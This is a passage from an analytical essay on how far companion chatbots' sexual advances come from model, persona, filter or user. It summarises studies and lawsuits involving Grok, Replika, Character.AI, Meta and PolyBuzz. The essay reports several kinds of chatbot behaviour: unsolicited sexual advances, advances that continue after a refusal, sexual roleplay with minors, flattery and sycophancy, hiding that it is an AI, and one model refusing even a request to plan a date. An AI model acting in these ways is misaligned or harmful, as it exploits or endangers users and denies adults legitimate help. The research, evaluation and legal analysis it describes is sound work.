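| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and people on Grok's website and app, could still do so |
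| 19 March | Grok's website and app limited their image generator, Imagine, to paying subscribers | Subscribers kept access |

By 9 January xAI must have known that many people were using Grok to make sexualised edits, but it kept the tool running for paying customers. For at least those five days, the edits therefore fit the grid's description of *adopted* behaviour, even if nobody at xAI had planned them. The January paywall can be defended as a safety measure, since it reduces the number of users and payment details make offenders easier to trace, but Grok's refusals also included a link to subscribe and unlock the feature.

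The case that xAI intended the sexualised use from the start is weaker for Grok's image editor than for Ani. An image editor has many innocent uses, and building one does not show that xAI wanted people to undress strangers with it. Grok was also known for an openly advertised "Spicy" mode, which Thubron contrasts with ChatGPT's restrictions. That mode shows that xAI wanted to offer sexual imagery, but not that it planned to sexualise real people without their consent.

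The announcement of 14 January gave outsiders a specific promise to test, much as the Model Spec did for ChatGPT. When users could still make the edits afterwards, xAI could have called this a bug, and a reader could have checked the edits against the promise and agreed. That defence becomes less convincing the longer the failure lasts, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026. Several governments had opened investigations or temporarily blocked Grok, so the company had good reason to check whether its restriction worked, and it could have switched off all editing of photographs of people while it did so.

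## Experiments that separate the model, the persona and the user

Someone with access to the model could measure how much of Ani's flirting is caused by her system prompt by running the same conversations with and without it. The prompt that circulated, if genuine, shows only what xAI asked the model to do, and the model might have flirted with the same users anyway.

### Changing one layer at a time

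In a controlled comparison, the researcher changes one thing, such as the model, the system prompt, the persona, the filter, the user's stated age or the user's tone, and keeps the rest of the conversation the same. If two batches of chats differ only in the persona, and the chatbot turns sexual more often in one batch than chance would explain, the persona caused the difference.

The researcher needs to run each condition many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. Each run needs to start without memories of earlier chats.

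Holding the conversation fixed is difficult. If the user's lines are scripted, they may make no sense after an unexpected reply. A second language model can play the user and respond sensibly, but it may start to flirt too, which changes the user's tone. A third method gives every model the same stored conversation up to a certain message and records only the next reply. This makes the comparison exact, but the earlier replies came from another chatbot. The method therefore can't detect a model whose own replies gradually lead it into romantic conversation, which may have happened with Bing Chat.

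The people who code the transcripts should work blind, without knowing which condition each one came from. A coder who knows that a persona is called a "seductress" may read flirtation into an ordinary greeting. Blinding is difficult when the user's tone is the variable, because the tone is visible in the transcript. One solution is to give one coder only the chatbot's messages and another only the user's. Each marks the first sexual message, and comparing the message numbers shows who initiated. This works for openly sexual messages but less well for a line such as "I'm on my way over", which depends on what came before it.

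A test of stated age can stop at the chatbot's first sexual reply, since the comparison needs nothing after that.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a companion app's model with and without its persona, using two scripts for an adult user. In the neutral script, the user talks about work and dinner. In the suggestive script, the user pays compliments and sets a romantic scene but writes nothing openly sexual, so if a chat becomes openly sexual, the chatbot started it. The researcher runs 200 chats for each of the four combinations. All the figures are invented.

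| | Neutral user | Suggestive user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 of 200 (0%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Model with persona | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The persona alone adds 15 percentage points and the suggestive user alone adds 20. If the two effects simply added up, the chatbot would turn sexual in 35% of chats when both were present. It does so in 60%, so the remaining 25 points come from the combination. Statisticians call this an interaction:

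60 − 15 − 20 + 0 = 25 points

Suppose a user complains about one of the 120 chats in the last cell, and both the user and the company want to identify a single cause. The company argues that the rate would have been 15% instead of 60% with a neutral user, so the user's behaviour accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points. The user argues that the rate would have been 20% without the persona, so the persona accounts for 40 points. Both calculations are correct, but they add up to 85 points instead of 60 because both include the 25 points that required the persona and the user's behaviour together.

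No further testing would settle how to divide those 25 points, just as no measurement could settle how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width. The experiment can measure narrower effects, such as how much the rate would fall if the company rewrote the persona. That is more useful for deciding what to fix, because the company can change the persona but not its users.

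With 200 chats in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 10 points either way, so the combined effect is clearly real. With 20, the margin would be about 32 points, and the same percentages could easily be due to chance.

Some published cases resemble a single cell of this table. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, one of the researchers asked a user-made character how old it was, and the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. This looks like the effect of a persona when the user is neutral. But this was one chat, with no comparison to the plain model, so we can't tell whether the persona was responsible.

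### What zero means

The plain model never turned sexual with the neutral user in 200 chats. That doesn't show that it never would. If the true rate is p and the chats are independent, the chance of seeing no sexual turn in n chats is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If n runs produce zero events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

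In this example, 3/200 is 1.5%, so the clean result is consistent with up to 15,000 sexual turns a day on an app with a million such chats a day. A small test can easily reveal common behaviour, but to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 chats without a single event.

The rule also applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand chats about dinner without a sexualised reply would not show how the model answers a user who has just been through a divorce.

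### The roles in Replika users' screenshots

Most research on companion apps has had to use existing conversations. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* used 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to Replika's main Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Many were screenshots, so the researchers extracted the text automatically and identified the speaker by position, with Replika on the left and the user on the right. This gave them the actual words of both sides, which the Google Play reviews of Replika did not.

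Two people coded a sample of 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human coders was acceptable (kappa = 0.66). The chatbot behaved harmfully in about 29% of the excerpts. The 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the harmful instances, or 4.7% of all the excerpts.

The researchers also defined four roles that the chatbot could play in a harmful exchange.

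| | The chatbot takes part directly | The chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot initiates | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| The user initiates | Facilitator | Enabler |

Replika is a perpetrator when it makes an unprompted sexual remark and a facilitator when it joins an unethical roleplay that the user started.

The study does not give the number of cases in each role, so it can't show how many of the 1,678 cases Replika started. The sexual misconduct category doesn't show this either, because it includes both advances that continued after a refusal and sexual conversations involving underage users, which either side could have started.

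Counting how often the user or Replika initiated the flirting would have been difficult because users chose where each excerpt began. If a user flirts for ten messages and then takes a screenshot of only the reply, Replika appears to have started it.

Users' choice of which conversations to share adds a larger bias. Suppose users start 900 sexual roleplays and Replika starts 100. Users post 1% of the ones they started, because these went as expected, and 20% of the ones that surprised them. The forum then receives 9 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Replika appears to have started 69% of the roleplays, when it really started 10%. (These figures are invented, and the bias could run the other way if users were proud of what they had persuaded Replika to do.)

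Posts about romance with chatbots seem to come disproportionately from people with complaints. In *Technically Love*, few of the users who wrote about the sexual side of these relationships thought their companion's behaviour was appropriately sexual. Many described unsolicited advances, while others were unhappy that their companion had become less sexually responsive.

Interviews include some people who would never post a screenshot. One participant in *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of roleplay companions, described repeatedly starting sexual conversations with a female character. Another said the chatbots sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Both patterns occur, but a handful of interviews can't show which is more common.

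### The same request to different models

A researcher who controls the requests can at least compare models. In April and May 2025, Lai sent four models 20 romantic or sexual roleplay requests, five at each of four levels of explicitness (*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, 2025). Lai scored the replies from 0 (a complete refusal) to 4 (a description of sexual activity).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, even one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o complied with romantic requests but politely declined as they became more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied at the two mildest levels, gave mixed responses at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes promised to keep things respectful before writing sexual content in the same reply. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with Claude, 1 with GPT-4o and 4 with both Gemini and DeepSeek.

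Since the requests were identical, the differences must come from the systems that answered them and not from language models in general. This test can't separate the effects of a system's training, any hidden instructions and any filter.

The study is also small. Claude refused all 20 requests, but by the 3/n rule it could still accept up to about 15% of similar ones. Lai does not report repeating any request, so DeepSeek's inconsistency could come from differences in wording or from randomness in its replies. The user asked for romance or sex every time, so the test could not show whether any of the models would have introduced either unprompted.

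Newer models have replaced all four, and studies from 2026 improve on parts of the method. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how models refuse harmful requests. The models complied 21% of the time, ranging from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B. For requests about sex-related crimes, 92% of replies did not comply. In 2% of all cases, an error message showed that a separate safety filter had blocked the request, so the researchers could distinguish some of the filter's refusals from the model's. However, the study tested requests about crime, so its results are a poor guide to how the models handle romance between adults.

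*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) systematically varied several features of a request, including the relationship between the people described, the type of behaviour, how strongly the victim had refused and whether there was a history of consent. In requests about married or cohabiting couples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse between 2 and 19 times out of 80, depending on the behaviour. A test of only one behaviour could have made the model look almost perfect or fairly unreliable.

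The effect of the consent history also depended on the model. ChatGPT 5.2 failed to refuse only 4% of the time when the history was not explicit, compared with 10–11% for the other histories. For Claude, a non-explicit history was one of the two that produced more failures. A researcher who tested only ChatGPT might have concluded that ambiguity makes chatbots more careful.

### The Social AI Design Code

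All these tests used requests that a chatbot might refuse, but a companion's romantic behaviour can also develop from small talk. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models respond to ordinary social messages. They first wrote a Social AI Design Code, with advice from psychologists and people who work in online safety. Its three principles are that chatbots should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake.

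The researchers drew on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept opening messages that had led to a violation of the code and used language models to rewrite near misses so that they would also lead to one. This produced 969 messages, 322 real and 647 rewritten, with 3,147 checks for violations, each covering one of nine behaviours, such as unrequested flattery, claiming to have emotions, or presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

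None of the study's checks covers sexual content, and the WildChat release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. The study is relevant because it covers several behaviours that a chatbot would also use to flirt, such as flattery and claims of emotion.

Grok-3 violated 67.3% of the checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest rate at 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%. The researchers selected messages that were likely to cause violations, so these aren't base rates. The results show that a company's models can change a lot within two years, so we can't use evidence about Grok-3 to judge Grok-4.7.

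An overall improvement can also hide a setback. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7, although the Opus models' overall rate changed little during 2026. A company that checked only the overall rate would have missed this, and could miss an increase in flirtation in the same way.

In one part of the study, Huang and colleagues varied only how much Claude Opus 4.6 could reason before it answered, from none to 10,000 tokens (pieces of text). The violation rate stayed between 30.8% and 31.6%, so more reasoning did not help.

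The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations by supplying the stored conversation up to each user message. Every model tested both ways failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of single messages, partly because a conversation gives a model several chances to fail. The change in ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, mainly because they used more flattery and artificially human speech. A model's first reply may therefore not reliably predict how it will behave in a long companion chat.

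The study mostly covers the top row of the worked example, where the model has no companion persona, so we cannot infer from Grok-4.7's low rate how it would behave if a company told it to play a jealous girlfriend. Under the code, an informed adult may also ask for roleplay and override the defaults, so a romantic persona an adult has chosen would not necessarily violate the code.

### Training for warmth

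Developers can give a chatbot a personality through training as well as through persona instructions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how training a model to be friendlier affects its factual errors and its sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. The study did not measure sexual behaviour.

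The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, after filtering out sexual and other unsuitable material. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the chatbot's replies to be warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original. They evaluated more than 400,000 responses in all, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*.

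The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 11 points when the user expressed a mistaken belief. The instructions for the training data had specifically called for accuracy.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, is the likely cause. Asking the original models to be warm through a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Comparing the two methods separates the effects of training from those of the system prompt, which are hard to tell apart in a finished product.

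The study makes it more plausible that training for warmth could also produce flirtation, because training for one trait changed another that nobody had targeted. However, the warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so warmth did not weaken all their safeguards. But a model can keep refusing such requests and still become flirtatious in small talk, where there is no request to refuse.

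To find out, a researcher could adapt the experiment by giving neutral conversations to the original, warm and cold versions of a model and having blind coders record which versions initiate romantic or sexual content. If only the warm version did so, the flirtation would be emergent behaviour with a known cause.

### Testing a live app

Ibrahim and colleagues could retrain their models. Outsiders who test a companion app have to take the product as it is.

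| Layer | What the developer can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the old and new versions side by side | Use whichever version the app supplies |
| System prompt | Add or remove a single line | Guess its contents or rely on a leak |
| Persona | Replace it and keep everything else | Choose from a menu, or write a character if the app allows it |
| Filter | Switch it off and record what it would have blocked | See what gets through, and sometimes a notice that something didn't |
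| Memory | Clear it or insert a chosen history | Start a new account and build up a history |
| Stated age | Change one field | Register again with another birthday |
| User's tone | Script it | Script it |

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) automated a web browser to test Replika, which has no public interface for researchers. Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine invented users with problems such as depression, trauma or an eating disorder. A second program checked that each message suited the character before sending it. Because new accounts often behave differently from established ones, every invented user first exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with Replika.

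The researchers then steered the conversations through 25 risky scenarios and had GPT-5 label the replies. It labelled 48.6% of Replika's replies as harmful in a risky sexual roleplay, compared with 2.1% in a roleplay about consent. The accounts and settings were the same, so the difference looks like a strong effect of what the user said.

However, part of the difference may come from the labels. Playing along counts as harmful in a violent roleplay but not in a respectful one. About 91% of Replika's replies across the whole study supported or mirrored the user, so it may have done much the same thing in both scenarios. That would mean the app tends to follow the user's lead, even where it should stop.

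Juneja and Lomidze's study can't show whether Replika would have initiated sexual conversation, because the scenarios introduced the subject. It also can't isolate the effect of the relationship setting, because all the accounts were paid and set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. An outsider could repeat the neutral conversations in "friend" mode, which would help to explain the advances that reviewers complained about.

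On the same scenarios, 35.7% of Character.AI's replies were labelled harmful, against 15.2% of Replika's. This difference can't be attributed to the underlying models, because the two apps differ in many ways at once. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) evaluated the five most popular companion apps and found that erotica and game-like features such as levels were common, but that features varied considerably between apps. Any of these features could affect how a chatbot talks.

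A live app may also change without notice during the experiment. Suppose a researcher tests the neutral user on Monday and the suggestive user on Friday, and the company loosens its filter on Wednesday. The chatbot turns sexual more often on Friday, and the researcher wrongly attributes the increase to the user's tone. Researchers can avoid this by mixing chats from all the conditions and running them over the same days, so that an update affects each condition equally. Repeating a small, fixed set of chats every day would also help them detect when the app had changed.

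Neither precaution helps someone who tries to replicate the study six months later. If the first team found sexual turns in 15% of chats and the second finds 3%, the first result may have been wrong, or the company may have replaced the model, rewritten the persona or tightened the filter. Users also have trouble telling whether the system has changed. In one post quoted in *Technically Love*, a user asks, "Was the filter reinforced this month?"

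Juneja and Lomidze acknowledge that their results describe the system at one point in time. Researchers can avoid this limitation by using models they can download and keep, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for four of their five models. For a commercial companion, only the company can preserve the old model together with its prompt, persona and filter settings. If it does, an independent expert could rerun a disputed conversation a few hundred times, with and without the persona, even years later.

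## How courts and regulators attribute sexual behaviour to design

A court may never need an experiment that separates the persona's effect from the user's, though one could help explain a chatbot's sexual advances. In most lawsuits over harmful products, the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. It is usually enough that the company sold something unsafe, took too little care or misled people about the risk, and a company can do any of these without planning for its chatbot to make sexual advances.

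### Four legal tests and one chatbot

Four kinds of claim recur in the American cases. The details vary by state, so these are general definitions.

- *Defective design*: the product carried a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. In some states a claimant can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- *Failure to warn*: the company did not give a reasonable warning of a risk that it knew about or should have known about.
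- *Negligence*: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken against a foreseeable risk, and this caused harm.
- *Deceptive practice*: the company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them.

| Claim | Must the company have intended the behaviour? | Must it have known of the risk? | Must the risk have been foreseeable? |
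|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | No | No | Usually |
| Failure to warn | No | No, if it should have known | Yes |
| Negligence | No | No, though knowledge makes the claim stronger | Yes |
| Deceptive practice | No | Not under federal law, but some states require a knowing deception | Rarely an issue |

Suppose a companion app, advertised as "a friend who respects your limits", makes sexual advances to adults who have chosen its "friend" mode. The advances arose because the company trained the model on ratings from all its users, and no employee wrote them. Two thousand users have complained, and an engineer has found that a filter for "friend" mode would stop 90% of the advances.

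In a defective design claim, the filter is the reasonable alternative design, and it doesn't matter that the flirting was emergent. The company could still argue that the filter would spoil the app by blocking harmless affection. The failure-to-warn claim is simpler, because the company had learned of the risk from complaints but didn't mention it on its sign-up page.

Negligence depends on whether the precaution was worth taking. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947, under which a company is careless if

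B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose 50,000 users a year receive unwanted advances, and one in 1,000 of them suffers serious distress that costs $20,000. The yearly harm is 50 × $20,000, or $1 million, and the filter would prevent $900,000 of it. If the filter costs $200,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent. Juries rarely calculate like this, and nobody can price distress so exactly. But no term in the formula represents what the company wanted.

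The deception claim is based on the advertisement. The company promised that the chatbot would be a friend who respects limits, and continued to promise this after 2,000 people had told the company that it did not.

The first three claims are seriously weak in this example because they normally require an injury. Courts are wary of compensating purely emotional harm, so an adult who was merely annoyed by the flirting would probably lose. This helps explain why the leading lawsuits concern children and deaths. A state that sues over deceptive advertising usually doesn't need to identify an injured user.

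A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress still requires proof that the company's outrageous conduct was deliberate or reckless. Proof of deliberate wrongdoing can also increase damages and penalties, so a company's internal messages may affect how much it pays even when they are not needed to prove liability.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was an early test of these claims against a chatbot company. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss it. According to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, the company argued that the app's output was protected speech or, alternatively, that the app was a service and not a product. Product liability law generally doesn't cover services.

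On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) stresses that she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death.

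The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while the plot of a romance is expression. A sexual advance by the chatbot is harder to classify, because the model's training and filters produce it but it consists entirely of words. Garcia could avoid some of this difficulty by complaining that the app let a 14-year-old have such conversations at all.

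Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by Cheddar. She thought the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism quotes her. But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, "does not apply here". Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, reported more accurately that the company's argument had failed "at least for now".

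Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism attributes this to the difficulty of proving such distress when the person who suffered it has died, so the dismissal is not a finding about what Character.AI intended.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits out of court, including Garcia's (AFP, *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the app's design had produced the sexual conversations, what part Setzer's edits played, or whether the conversations contributed to his death. The settlement is poor evidence on any of these questions, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial as well as because it expects to lose. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and the legal scholar Eric Goldman warned after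 it that such early victories might prove to be "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta did reach a verdict. It had two phases, and only the second produced a ruling on chatbots.

In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. Meta's lawyer told the jurors that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and so "did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026)). The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026, after deliberating for less than a day. TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation* reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly violated New Mexico's consumer protection law and engaged in unconscionable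 conduct.

The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told them to count the under-18s in New Mexico who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The count doesn't separate the risks of Meta's chatbots from its other risks, so nobody can say how much of the penalty, if any, was for chatbots.

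In the second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment, and to change how its platforms work for five years.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court made 79 numbered findings of fact in its ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), one of which concerns chatbots. That finding records testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. The judge cited Damon McCoy on addictive features such as autoplay, but did not mention the failure rate of up to 67% that NYU Tandon says McCoy presented. The judge also did not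 discuss the Content Risk Standards or the messages about Zuckerberg's views on chatbots.

The chatbot evidence had a clearer effect on the remedy. Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order applies whether the user or the chatbot first makes the conversation sexual.

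His reasoning also counters the defence that users misuse chatbots. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended. He considered such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

A developer can fairly object to being held liable for a user who spends hours defeating its safeguards. In product liability law, misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable can defeat a claim, and a user's own fault can often reduce the damages. Unforeseeable misuse is a much weaker defence when the developer has already described that kind of misuse in court.

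Meta also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Biedscheid held that it did not bar the state's claim, which concerned the platforms' design. He did not rule on how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's replies. The law seems poorly suited to those replies, because the company's own model writes them. A greeting that a user wrote for a persona is closer to an ordinary post.

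Meta said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The chatbot order may be vulnerable. Biedscheid refused to restrict Meta's recommendation algorithms partly because doing so would probably violate the First Amendment, but he restricted what chatbots may discuss without considering the same objection. (New Mexico's $25 billion award against Meta in October 2026 came from a different case, about Facebook privacy, which PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports.)

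### Regulators in Italy, the United States and elsewhere

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for breaches of data protection law. Reports of unsuitable replies had helped to prompt the Garante's first order in 2023, but the fine was based on findings that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante could have fined Luka for these breaches even if Replika had never flirted with users. The decision supports the criticism that Luka failed to protect children, but it doesn't help to establish whether Luka designed Replika to make advances.

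In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. Luka was not among them. The FTC's questions covered how the seven companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing. The answers could include records that outside researchers lack, such as who approved a flirtatious persona and what the tests had shown.

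Regulators reacted faster to Grok's sexualised edits of real people's photographs. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers who advise companies on such investigations, lists two American responses. California opened an investigation on 14 January 2026, the day xAI announced its restriction on X, and 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action on 23 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

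Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both are applying laws that require large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. A company can break such a law by releasing an image editor without a proper risk assessment, even if it didn't want anyone to use the tool to undress strangers. Investigators therefore need to establish what X assessed and when, which is much easier to document than Musk's intentions.

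### Rules that apply whatever the cause

Lawmakers can also regulate a chatbot's output or safeguards directly, so nobody has to trace a sexual advance to a persona or a training run. The rules below differ mainly in how much they require of a company and what it must know before they apply.

| Rule | What the company must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | The operator knows that the user is a minor |
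| New Mexico's order against Meta, August 2026 | Prohibit and prevent romantic or sexualised chats | The user is under 18 and in New Mexico |
| The federal Take It Down Act, whose removal duty began in May 2026 | Remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request |
| A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 | Stop offering AI companions to minors | The user is a minor |

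SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where users might otherwise be misled, and lets people injured by a violation sue. A chatbot that plays a child's romantic partner in text may not break the law's sexual content rule if it produces no sexual images and doesn't tell the child to do anything sexual. The rule applies only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives operators some reason not to find out how old their users are.

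The New Mexico order covers more behaviour but may be impossible to obey perfectly. Meta had 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. If each user received 500 chatbot replies a month, and Meta's safeguards missed one romantic reply in every 10 million replies (both figures are invented), about ten would get through each month. Meta would almost certainly be meeting a duty to take reasonable measures, but it would breach a literal duty to prevent such replies about ten times a month. Its only sure way to comply with the literal duty would be to block teenagers from using the chatbots. The order doesn't set a tolerance, though a judge might well overlook ten failures in 98 million replies.

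The Take It Down Act applies only after an image is published. It helps a woman remove a picture Grok has made of her, but does not require xAI to stop Grok from making another.

California also adopted a law in September 2026 that prohibits social media companies from providing addictive features to users under 16, starting in January 2027. AFP reports that Google, TikTok and Meta have each sued to block it. Such a law could apply to a notification that draws a teenager back to an app without anyone having to interpret the conversation, though whether it covers a particular companion chatbot would depend on the law's definitions.

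### The PolyBuzz suit

A case filed in Los Angeles in December 2026 combines several of these approaches. A California mother is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz, over alleged sexual roleplay between a chatbot and her nine-year-old daughter. KTVU's *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl*, which relied on a press release from the family's lawyers, lists claims including negligence, product liability, violations of SB 243 and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Neither company had commented by 4 December, when Barmann (2026) reported the case in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm*, and no court has tested the allegations.

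Much of the pleaded evidence comes from outside the conversation. The mother alleges that her daughter found PolyBuzz through a YouTube advertisement, and that Google knew the YouTube account belonged to a child. Even if this is true, an automated system may have shown her the advertisement without any employee deciding to show PolyBuzz to children. The advertisement's targeting settings would show whom Cloud Whale had asked to reach.

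Google's app store rated PolyBuzz for ages 17 and over. The rating helps the mother argue that the companies knew the content was wrong for a nine-year-old, yet the girl could allegedly download the app without any check. The defendants can present it as a warning, but that defence would be more persuasive if a parent had seen the rating. KTVU reports that the download did not trigger a password prompt or a notification to the parents.

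According to the complaint, the girl told the chatbot straight away that she was under 13. This could satisfy SB 243's requirement that the operator knows the user is a minor, but Cloud Whale might reply that no human read the message. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its software has received. If the court decided that it doesn't, an operator could avoid the duty by never checking messages for such statements.

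PolyBuzz also has a "teen mode" that blocks age-inappropriate conversations and that users can't switch off once they turn it on. This may be the most useful fact in the case for a design claim, because it suggests a safer alternative already existed. Cloud Whale could have made the mode start automatically when a user gave an age under 18.

Barmann writes that PolyBuzz's bots are "designed to initiate" flirtatious conversation. If the bots' persona instructions confirm this, the flirting was specified behaviour. The mother could win on negligence or defective design without proving this, but such evidence would greatly help her claim of intentional infliction. The banner advertisements and paid tokens that KTVU mentions show that the companies could profit from the girl's use, but not that either wanted a child to have these conversations.

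### Speech and foreseeability

Developers' strongest argument against broad liability is based on free speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported Character.AI's attempt to appeal Conway's ruling. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as an integral tool for communication and creating knowledge. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. A novelist doesn't have to pay damages because a love scene upset a reader. If chatbot companies had to pay in similar cases, they might remove romance altogether, including for the adults who want it.

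This concern is reasonable for adults, and Conway's recognition of users' right to receive the output allows for it. The law gives companies less protection when they supply sexual material to children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But in 2011 it struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, so a state can't ban material for minors just because it considers the material unsuitable. New Mexico's order covers both romantic and sexual conversation, and Meta has a better argument for a teenager's right to an innocent love story than for a right to explicit roleplay.

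The speech argument is also weaker against rules that don't restrict what a chatbot says. A company can check ages, honour a "friend" setting or stop sending notifications without a judge deciding which words are allowed.

Developers also argue that they can't foresee every output, but a claimant normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could fairly have argued in 2019 that it didn't foresee the problem when a reversed sign in its training code made GPT-2 write sexually explicit text. A company that releases a companion app today would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't foresee unwanted sexual advances.

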